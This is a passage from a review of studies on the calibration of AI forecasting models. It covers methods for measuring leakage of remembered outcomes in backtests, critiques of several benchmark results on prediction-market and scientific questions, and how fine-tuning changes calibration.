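A pull of this kind also changes the reliability curve. Suppose that, without leakage, a calibrated model gives 0.3 to 100 events, of which 30 happen. A pull of one half moves its forecasts to 0.65 for those 30 and to 0.15 for the other 70. The model now looks badly underconfident, because every event at 0.65 happens and none at 0.15 do. If its forecasts without leakage were overconfident, the same pull could bring its curve back to the diagonal, as leaked search results can.

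### Two ways to measure a leak

The amount of leakage can't be determined from the scores alone, so Zhang and Stadie also use outside information, either a known cutoff or a second model.

A known cutoff helps measure leakage because background knowledge goes out of date gradually, while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.15 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.19 on those that resolved just after. The sudden rise of 0.04 measures the leakage near that date. Statisticians call this method a *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that the cutoff date is right and that accuracy without leakage wouldn't jump there. Estimating leakage on questions from a year earlier also requires assuming that the post-cutoff trend holds before the cutoff, which failed on Zhang and Stadie's own data from coding tests.

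The jump can also understate the leakage. News articles published before an election may leave little doubt about who will win, so a model can do well on questions just after its cutoff without having seen the results. And outcomes from the last few weeks before the cutoff may have had little time to reach the training text.

The other method, *difference-in-differences*, uses a clean model, one whose cutoff comes before all the questions. Suppose the audited model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20 across its cutoff, while the clean model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 across the same date. The clean model's training data contains none of the outcomes, so its increase of 0.03 reflects staler knowledge and harder questions. Subtracting this from the audited model's increase of 0.05 leaves 0.02 for leakage, which makes the corrected score on the earlier questions 0.17.

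The clean model can be better or worse overall, but its accuracy has to change by the same amount as the audited model's would without leakage. Nobody can fully check this, because the audited model's scores without leakage are missing for the period before the cutoff. The requirement is also hard to meet, since a clean model has an earlier cutoff and its knowledge is already staler when the questions begin. A clean model too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge shows little decline, so using it makes the leakage look larger than it is.

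Both methods correct scores that grade forecasts one at a time, such as the Brier score, but they can't repair an ECE.

Zhang and Stadie also propose a warning sign based on calibration. They ask the same question in several phrasings, average the answers, and check whether *o* − *p* tends to be positive when *p* is high and negative when it is low, which is the underconfident pattern that a partial pull produces. But the honest forecasts have to be calibrated first, and the models' were far from it. For Qwen3.5-35B, they fitted a correction that divides the log odds of every forecast by a constant. The best constant was 8, the largest value they allowed. Dividing by 8 turns a forecast of 0.99 into 0.64. The fit used 168 questions on which the crowd was between 25% and 75%, so it describes overconfidence only on hard questions. On frontier models, the warning sign failed a preset stability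 check, and they don't rely on it there.

### Planting leaks in twin models

To test these methods where the true answer was known, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on about 95 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in news-style documents, written by another model, about ForecastBench questions that had resolved before a simulated cutoff in April 2026. One copy was trained on documents that stated the real outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, leaving only the background.

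They chose 988 questions on which the base model wasn't already confidently right and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document. They then computed each twin's probabilities from its likelihoods for "Yes" and "No".

One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. Scores did not improve on questions with no document. The twin without answers beat the original model by 0.036 on the topics covered in its training documents. Legitimate background knowledge therefore improved the score almost as much as sixteen copies of the answer, which helps explain why it is hard to tell the two apart with a simple comparison.

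Zhang and Stadie then tested the formula. They estimated *w* from how far the forecasts had moved and used it to predict the savings in five groups of questions, sorted by how wrong the clean twin had been. The predictions fell within the 95% interval in four of the five groups at 16 copies and in three at 64. At 64 copies, the saving rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula overestimated the saving in the hardest group, where the pull was weaker.

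Some of that thirteenfold rise may come from the sorting. If a group is chosen because the clean twin did badly on it, the other twin can easily look better by chance. When Zhang and Stadie instead sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been before the outcome, the savings at 64 copies were 0.053 for the most uncertain third and 0.068 for each of the other two. An auditor therefore can't find the most inflated scores just by looking for questions that seemed uncertain at the time.

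The boundary method located the planted leak correctly. The twin model trained on the answers showed a jump of 0.052 at the pretended cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other twin. A false cutoff 120 days earlier produced no significant jump. But the jump at the pretended cutoff was about twice the true improvement, which averaged 0.024 per planted question.

Part of the difference comes from a side effect on calibration. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", and the twin that read them became more inclined to answer "no" to everything, lowering its average probability of "yes" by about nine percentage points. This cost little before the cutoff, where 17 to 18% of the answers were "yes". After it, 35.5% were "yes", and the same lean worsened the Brier score by 0.028. The later scores got worse as well as the earlier ones getting better, and a jump can't separate the two. (Organic training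 data is less concentrated than these documents, so the side effect is probably smaller in ordinary models.)

### What the tests found in frontier models

Zhang and Stadie first looked for jumps at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison, and found no significant jump for any of the four. They then compared Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3 with GPT-5, whose cutoff was early enough to make it clean. All five had scored better on the earlier questions, by 0.006 to 0.060. After adjustment against GPT-5, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly above zero.

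These results don't rule out leakage, because the smallest leak that either test could reliably detect was between about 0.05 and 0.11, and the leak planted in the twins averaged 0.024 per question. Two of the adjusted estimates were significantly negative, which suggests that subtracting GPT-5's decline removed too much. Using the old and weak GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model instead of GPT-5 raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of clean model.

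One comparison did find a leak. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with live forecasts that two older models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had made on the same ForecastBench questions. The live forecasts can't contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The drop is more than twice the margin by which the best Claude model beat a base-rate forecast in the Polymarket test described earlier.

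The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Similar comparisons at dates without a cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048, so chance or drift can account for a fair amount of the effect. Still, the jump of 0.078 is larger than any of these, and it occurs at the cutoff, as expected from leakage. A backtest of GPT-5.5 on events from before December 2025 probably overstates its performance.

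### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An easier approach is to instruct the model to ignore what it knows about later events. GPT-4o's growth forecasts, described in the first section, showed no sign that the model followed such an instruction. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on nine models, using 201 Metaculus questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 that had resolved after. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested models on Polymarket.) The models were told to answer using only knowledge available before 1 January 2023.

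If the instruction worked fully, the models would do equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars heavily.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little once the instruction was in place. Between 98% and 99% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the pretended date, but the forecasts still scored better on the older questions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length made slightly fewer such references but had larger gaps, 0.097 against 0.067 for the others. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its reasoning suggested a historical rate of around 10 to 20%, but it answered 4%. The text doesn't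 show whether the lower figure came from sound judgement or the influence of a remembered outcome.

Zhang and Stadie argue that a gap in scores between older and newer questions isn't enough to prove that the models remembered outcomes. Li and colleagues have better evidence than the gap alone. Metaculus forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with early Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the later cutoff, scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, but on questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21).

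This comparison doesn't fully isolate remembered outcomes, because DeepSeek was also trained on more recent background information. But in a backtest with an as-of date of January 2023, both count as leakage, and the instruction failed to keep them out.

### Checking the date of every claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to enforce the as-of date by checking the claims in the model's written reasons. In their system, TimeSPEC, the model searches with a date filter, then drafts a forecast and an explanation. A checking step splits the explanation into single claims, looks up when each became public, and discards any that became public after the as-of date. The model searches again to replace the discarded claims, and the system checks the new ones too. A final step makes the forecast from only the question and the remaining claims.

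One way to measure leakage is to remove claims in many combinations and record how the prediction changes. This gives each claim a weight, its *Shapley value*, which comes from a game theory method for dividing credit. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that belongs to claims from after the as-of date.

They tested 1,942 old questions from Autocast, which the models could have memorized, and 827 newer ones from ForecastBench, which resolved after all the models' cutoffs. For Qwen3.5-35B the results were:

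| Method | Leakage rate, old questions | Brier score, old questions | Leakage rate, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 0.195 | 0.6% |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 | 0.5% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 0.146 | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 | 3.7% |

TimeSPEC removed most of the visible leakage and kept most of the benefit of search. The pattern was similar for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, though search helped them less.

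How much the checking lowered the score depended on the task. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to rank shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, just before the pandemic. With only a date instruction, it scored 0.704, where 0.5 means no relation to the true order. TimeSPEC reduced this to 0.613. On US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence is public before the ruling, the two scores were almost identical (0.815 and 0.818).

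Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. The leakage rate was still 12%, and TimeSPEC checks only what the model writes down. When models simulated ignorance, their explanations looked free of later knowledge, but their forecasts still benefited from it. The same could happen with TimeSPEC, because its final step still uses a model that may recognize the question. Zhang and colleagues concede that the model's memory is blocked rather than removed.

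When forecasting, a model normally draws on impressions it can't trace to a dated page, including a rough sense of how often similar events happen. TimeSPEC discards much of this, so a reliability curve from its forecasts would measure the calibration of the whole checking system, which might not match the model's calibration in ordinary use.

### Hiding names and dates

If a model can't tell which event it is forecasting, it can't recall the outcome. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) disguises five real stories, including the US ruling on TikTok and a tariff dispute. It replaces every name and shifts all of a story's dates by the same amount, up to 180 days in either direction. Three language models then try to identify the story. If one of them gets close, the names or dates change again, for up to five rounds. The tested model reads the disguised story up to a certain date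 and forecasts what follows.

Restoring the real names and dates raised the average score for probabilities by only one point out of 100. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that memory wasn't helping much. That may be true here, because the models read a detailed timeline and need to recall less. It could also mean that the models recognized the events even with the names and dates disguised. The small effect doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, where models receive only a sentence or two and have to supply the rest.

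SocietyBench calls this measure a calibration score, but it is 100 minus the weighted average distance between forecast and outcome, in percentage points. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 75.3, so its forecasts missed by about 25 points on average. As noted for the Brier Index, scoring by plain distance rewards exaggeration. If 70% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives each event 70% misses by 42 points on average, while one who always answers 100% misses by only 30. Wang and colleagues report that the models rank in the same order under the Brier and log scores. This supports the ranking but does not show whether events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The 25,364 questions in each language edition come from just five stories, so their outcomes are far from independent.

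Disguising the stories removes legitimate knowledge along with the answers. A forecaster in 2025 could have used knowledge of Donald Trump's earlier tariff threats, or of how a particular court tends to rule. Without the names, the model has to rely on the supplied timeline and general patterns. Moving a story by six months can also put a winter event in summer or separate a vote from the usual election season. Good calibration on disguised stories would be a useful finding, but it wouldn't establish that the model is well calibrated on the real ones.

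### Models trained only on older text

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text written up to the as-of date. Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT take this approach, with training text divided by date. A model trained on text up to 2015 can't have memorized the events of 2016, so researchers can test it on years of later events without waiting for new ones.

It can do this only if the training text is dated correctly, and web pages with wrong dates or later edits cause the same problem here as in search. Each new as-of date also requires another round of training, which only someone who controls the model can do.

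Current commercial models are even harder to test this way, because nobody outside the developer can retrain GPT-5.5 without the text from its last few years. Zhang and Stadie point out that a clean stand-in would need a cutoff before every test question, which would leave it too outdated to represent the original. A date-limited model gives clean evidence about its own calibration, but a larger model with different tuning may not be calibrated the same way.

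## Reliability of the probabilities that chat models state

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers ask tuned models for a probability and compare it with a known outcome. Most of these studies allow no search, so the model has only its training and can't see later web pages. Some studies report severe overconfidence, while others report hedging, meaning forecasts too close to 50%. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers interpret the models' numbers.

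### Polymarket questions with no context

Li and colleagues asked four Claude and two Qwen models 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the later questions, the Claude models modestly beat a constant base-rate forecast (0.183 to 0.192, against about 0.216). Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, too close to the base-rate forecast to count as better. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, by 0.009.

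The models saw only the question, without news, a market price or an as-of date. Judging whether something will happen by a deadline is hard without knowing how near the deadline is, so the models would probably score better with a date in the prompt.

Li and colleagues split the Brier score into Murphy's terms for one model, which they call "Opus" without giving the version:

| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
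|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination term | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome variance | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

A calibration term of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency (95% interval about 8 to 14). This gap is at the better end of the range that Bosse and colleagues found on questions written in advance. Perfect calibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The bigger weakness is discrimination, which is 0.034 out of a possible 0.215.

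Only Opus 4.1 and the two Qwen models are tested entirely on events after their cutoffs, because the later questions start before the listed cutoffs of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Only 51 of the 1,501 later questions resolved before Opus 4.6's training cutoff, and even fewer resolved before Sonnet 4.5's. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure is 488 of 1,152, or 42%. (Sonnet 4.6 failed to return a usable probability on about 350 of the later questions.) Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other models, so there is no sign that it remembered outcomes, but similar scores are only weak evidence that it didn't.

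Murphy's decomposition doesn't show the direction of the error, because its calibration term squares each gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of pairs of Claude models have an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions, up from 0.53 on the earlier ones. They take this as a sign of hedging, in which the models all give probabilities closer to the base rate when they don't know the answer.

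That inference is weak, since any two models that give similar forecasts will have similar errors. Suppose two models give 90% to the same ten events and seven happen. Each model's squared error is 0.01 on the seven events that happen and 0.81 on the three that don't, so their errors are perfectly correlated, yet both models are overconfident. Only a reliability curve could settle the question, and Li and colleagues don't show one.

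### Kalshi questions, and what the number means

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse calibration. Five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025, 40% of which resolved "yes". The models saw each question and its rules but couldn't search. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning. Only Claude had a better Brier score than the 0.24 earned by forecasting the base rate for every question.

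(The questions resolved after 1 October, and Nel lists the cutoffs of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only as "October 2025", so a few may fall inside those models' training data.)

The prompt probably caused much of the apparent miscalibration. The model must answer "yes" or "no", then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". The prompt also includes a note that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. A model that gives an event a 10% chance should write "no" and 10, but it could easily write "no" and 90, meaning that it is 90% sure of the "no".

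GPT-5.2 seems to have almost always stated its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but 299 of its 300 numbers are above 50. Nel scores every number as the probability of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counts as a very bad forecast. In the top bin, GPT-5.2's 104 numbers average 96%, but only 34% of those events happened. That is very poor calibration if the numbers are probabilities of "yes", but not if most of them came with the answer "no".

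Nel also reports how confident each model was in its own answer, and this figure comes out the same whichever way the model wrote the number. Together with the published bins, it is enough to work out roughly what the Brier scores would have been without the mix-up:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers above 50% | Published Brier score | Corrected Brier score | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
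| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.227 | about 0.22 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.339 | about 0.22 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.347 | about 0.24 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.433 | about 0.25 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.346 | about 0.26 | 16.0 points |

On this reading, the results give little support to the claim that four of the five models do worse than the base rate. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so all five scores are within about one or two standard errors of 0.24.

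The models are still overconfident. GPT-5.2's average confidence in its answers was 80%, but 65% of them were right. Answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong between 15% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 32% of the time (Qwen3-235B). There is much weaker support for Nel's finding that GPT-5.2's calibration error is three times Claude's, and for the conclusion that extended reasoning hurts calibration, because both rely on ECEs that include the mix-up.

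Claude's numbers mostly agree with its answers, so its reliability curve can be taken at face value:

| Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts | Average forecast | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 5% | 36 | 19% |
| 10 to 50% | 30% | 141 | 30% |
| 50 to 90% | 67% | 103 | 55% |
| Above 90% | 95% | 20 | 70% |

Claude's stated probabilities are too extreme at both ends of the scale and slightly too high overall. In the outer rows, the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies are around four or five standard errors, too large to be due to chance if the questions are independent.

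Claude's ECE of 0.120 overstates its miscalibration, because chance alone would produce about 0.06 on a test of this size. Its calibration term is 0.020, of which chance would supply about 0.006. The remaining 0.014 or so is close to the 0.012 that Li and colleagues found for "Opus" on Polymarket. The two studies therefore roughly agree on Anthropic's largest models, although their conclusions sound very different.

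### How topic and news change the picture

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, dated January to July 2025. They discarded most of them as trivial or personal, such as "Daily coinflip", and drew 150 from the remaining 392, with 25 on each of six topics. Four models answered each question twice, once with only the question and its creation date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date.

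The table gives the ECE without news, then with it. The averages in the last row are simple means of the six topics.

| Topic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
| Finance | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| Geopolitics | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
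| Politics | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Sports | 0.33 → 0.19 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.49 → 0.26 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| Technology | 0.27 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| Average | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.19 → 0.20 |

Karkar and Chopra conclude that calibration depends heavily on topic, and that news improves it in finance and sport but worsens it in entertainment and technology. With news, every model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in finance and rose in technology. But all four models answered the same 25 questions, so one surprising result could shift all their ECEs in the same direction.

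And 25 questions are far too few to measure an ECE. Spread over ten bins, they leave two or three per bin, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then average about 0.2. GPT-5's ECE of 0.19 is therefore what perfect calibration might look like in this test. It might also be poor calibration, since the test can't tell the two apart. (Li and colleagues' topic results are unsteady for the same reason: on 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.)

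GPT-4.1's figures are also distorted, probably by the same confusion as in the Kalshi study. On geopolitics without news, it got 22 of 25 answers right, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, a right answer could cost at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the score could not have exceeded

(22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34.

Some of its numbers must therefore contradict its answers. The prompt requires "YES/NO" and "the confidence" but doesn't specify whether that means confidence in the answer given or in "yes", while the scoring formula treats the number as the chance of "yes". Karkar and Chopra's examples use both readings. One model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.34 on whether the S&P 500 will close above 6,050, which makes sense only as a chance of "yes". Another answers "no" to a question about tariffs with a confidence of 0.85, which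 Karkar and Chopra describe as high.

Their examples of how news misleads are more useful than their ECEs, because they show what changed in individual forecasts:

- Asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June, a model gave a confident "no". After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. No such tariff came into force by the deadline.
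- Asked about the S&P 500, a model moved from "no" to "yes" because recent articles described record highs.
- Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model correctly took MATS for an academic programme. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model changed its answer to "no".

Karkar and Chopra compare the models with each other but not with a base-rate forecast. GPT-5's Brier score, averaged over the six topics, was 0.23 without news and 0.21 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

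### Scientific results before and after the cutoff

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. It is one of the few calibration studies to include a model released in 2026, GPT-5.4. For many of the 4,760 advances, a language model wrote a yes-or-no question about whether the result would appear by a given month, a version with a detail changed so that the answer became "no", and a four-way choice between technical approaches. The six models also stated how confident they were in their answers.

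On the yes-or-no questions, every model was overconfident. On the multiple-choice questions, two were almost perfectly calibrated:

| Model | Yes-or-no: confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Multiple choice: confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 50% | 0.204 | 85% | 82% | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 51% | 0.216 | 72% | 72% | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | 48% | 0.247 | 91% | 59% | 0.316 |
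| GPT-4o | 73% | 52% | 0.213 | 88% | 53% | 0.346 |

These accuracies give equal weight to the original and altered questions. Answering "no" to everything would have been right 57% of the time, because there are more altered questions than originals. A model that is 70% sure of every answer and right half the time has a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.245 from always giving "no" a 57% probability. So on yes-or-no questions, the models' confidence gave worse forecasts than the base rate alone.

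The figures above pool events from before and after each model's cutoff. For three models and a sample of 500 events, Wu and colleagues also give ECEs on either side of it. Without search they were:

| Model | Original claims, before → after | Altered claims, before → after | Multiple choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.040 → 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.074 → 0.040 |
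| DeepSeek R1 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.497 → 0.564 | 0.252 → 0.332 |

Most of these changes are small. GPT-5.4 remained well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about events after its training cutoff, though only 123 of the 500 events were that recent. Its training data may have included the papers on which the other 377 are based, but if so, they had little effect on its answers.

The ECE in the columns for original and altered claims mainly reflects how often the model answered "yes" to the originals and "no" to the altered claims, rather than calibration in the ordinary sense. This is because every original claim came true and the study labels every altered one "no". Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to 27% of the original claims and 30% of the altered ones. Its tendency to answer "no" makes it look very poorly calibrated on the originals and much better on the altered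 claims.

The questions also share a fault with the news-based ones described earlier, because they were written from published results. One is whether a method will show, by December 2025, that a particular kind of opioid agonist strengthens pain relief in mice without further affecting breathing or the heart. A sensible forecaster would give any finding that specific a probability near zero, but this one came true. The "no" labels are uncertain too, because they mean only that the paper's abstract doesn't support the altered claim, and another paper might. It is fair to call the models overconfident on these questions, but the size of the error wouldn't carry over to questions that people wrote in advance.

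### Why some studies find overconfidence and others hedging

In the Kalshi study, confusion over the meaning of "confidence" made moderate overconfidence look extreme, because an answer of "90% sure of no" was scored as a 90% chance of "yes". The moderate overconfidence remained after correction, and Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly followed the format, was still overconfident at both ends of the probability range. This error can't explain reports of hedging either, because it only makes forecasts look bolder than they were.

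Rounding to a few favoured numbers does little damage. If a calibrated forecaster rounds every probability to the nearest ten points, the Brier score rises by less than 0.001, and the errors above and below largely cancel in the reliability curve. Rounding consistently in one direction would matter more. A model that wrote 85% for anything between 65% and 85% would be overconfident by about ten points on those forecasts. Nel's bins are too wide to detect this.

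Wu and colleagues did find favoured values for dates. When they asked when an advance would appear, the answers clustered on particular months. Llama 3.3's gathered around mid-2025, close to the true average of February 2025, and it got the best score of the six models, although it did worst on multiple choice. A favoured number can therefore make a weak forecaster look good if it happens to lie near the average outcome. (All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. That is partly a result of the design, since advances that hadn't appeared by March 2026 couldn't be in the set.)

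*The mix of questions* can make the same model look overconfident or too cautious. A model that was 75% sure of every answer would look 15 points too cautious on easy questions, if it got 90% of them right, and 15 points overconfident on hard ones, if it got 60% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this in the scientific study. Its confidence was almost the same on both formats (71% and 72%), but its accuracy was 51% on yes-or-no questions and 72% on multiple choice, so it looked badly overconfident on the first and almost perfectly calibrated on the second. GPT-5.4 fits this pattern less well, because its confidence rose from 70% to 85% on the format where it was much more accurate.

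Question mix probably also contributes to the low ECEs in Prophet Arena's live test, where most questions have an easy "no" answer. The mix can't explain Claude's Kalshi curve, in which events that Claude rated nearly certain failed to happen 30% of the time.

*Retrieval* has no consistent effect on calibration in these studies. Providing news barely changed the average ECE of GPT-5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Karkar and Chopra's test. In Wu and colleagues' study, date-limited search lowered GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.152 to 0.060 on original claims from after its cutoff, but raised it from 0.211 to 0.461 on altered claims. The most likely explanation is that the articles made GPT-5.4 more inclined to answer "yes" to both kinds of claim. In a study using only claims that came true, this tendency would have looked like better calibration.

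The most direct evidence of hedging comes from forecasting systems that average several forecasts. If forecasts stay too close to 50%, pushing them outwards should improve their Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) multiplies the log odds of its average forecast by a constant and reports a clear improvement. With a constant of √3, for example, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. (A later section covers rescaling as a remedy.)

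The √3 push doesn't always improve forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) assumes that language models hedge and applies the push to its own averages, but the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Language models therefore don't always hedge, even when researchers average their forecasts.

Averaging several forecasts of the same event can produce a hedged probability even when none of the individual forecasts is hedged. Near 0% and 100%, errors can be larger in one direction than the other. If an event is 97% likely, one run can overshoot by at most three points while another undershoots by thirty. This pulls averages toward 50%, so an average of overconfident forecasts may be overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident, depending on how much the forecasts disagree.

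The football study *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averages the probabilities that seven model versions gave to a home win, a draw and an away win a day before each match. The calibration curves for these averages broadly follow the diagonal, with no consistent bias in either direction. This result is more reassuring for someone who averages the seven models than for someone who uses only one. For example, if one model gives the home side a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 50%, their average of 70% can be exactly right while the first model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

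## Base models compared with their tuned versions

The chat models in the previous section are all tuned. Nearly all the evidence that their base versions were well calibrated, and that tuning made them less so, comes from exam and trivia questions with known answers. Very little of it comes from forecasts. Because of this supposed loss of calibration, a common view is that anyone who wants trustworthy probabilities should use the base model.

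### Where the claim comes from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after tuning, using four-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects from the MMLU benchmark. OpenAI took the probability the model gave each of the letters A, B, C and D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and checked how often the letters in each bin were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, while the tuned model's matched them much less well.

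A forecast of 70% in these plots is therefore the probability the model assigned to a single answer letter, not a percentage it wrote. Every question already had a known answer.

Kadavath and colleagues had studied calibration on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions a year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) credits both works with showing that reinforcement learning from human preferences can miscalibrate a model by "collapsing" its probabilities onto a few outputs.

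Later work has stated this claim more broadly than the evidence supports. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, then warns that standard training will keep degrading calibration until developers start to measure it. The warning may be true for exam questions, but good calibration on those questions doesn't establish that a base model's forecasts are calibrated.

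### What tuning does to questions with known answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compare Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B with versions tuned in three ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example answers.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of answers that people preferred and lowers that of answers they rejected.
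- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

On MMLU, the base model was well calibrated and all three tuned versions were clearly overconfident. Luo and colleagues counted only the probability of the letter the model rated most likely, while OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four letters, but both tests used the same kind of question.

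They also measured the calibration error of three publicly released tuned models, then divided each model's *logits* (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a constant fitted on separate questions. This *temperature scaling* makes the model less confident on every question without changing which answer is most probable.

| Tuned model | ECE on MMLU | After scaling | ECE on medical questions | After scaling |
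|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.169 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.269 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.052 | 0.371 | 0.069 |

No ECE is reported for the base models, so the amount of calibration error added by tuning is unknown. But correcting the tuned models with a single constant removes most of their error, which suggests that they are mainly overconfident and still assign higher probabilities to likelier answers. The constant comes from exam questions, though, and may not suit forecasts.

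The pretraining objective may help explain this effect of tuning. Pretraining minimizes the log score, which is proper, so a model that gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time could improve its score by lowering its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues base a theory of calibration on this point, arguing that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

Reinforcement learning often uses a different reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "yes" is right 60% of the time and the model answers "yes" with probability *p*, its expected reward is

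0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*.

This is highest at *p* = 1, so the best policy is to always answer "yes". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also points out that such rewards score confident errors and cautious guesses the same, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

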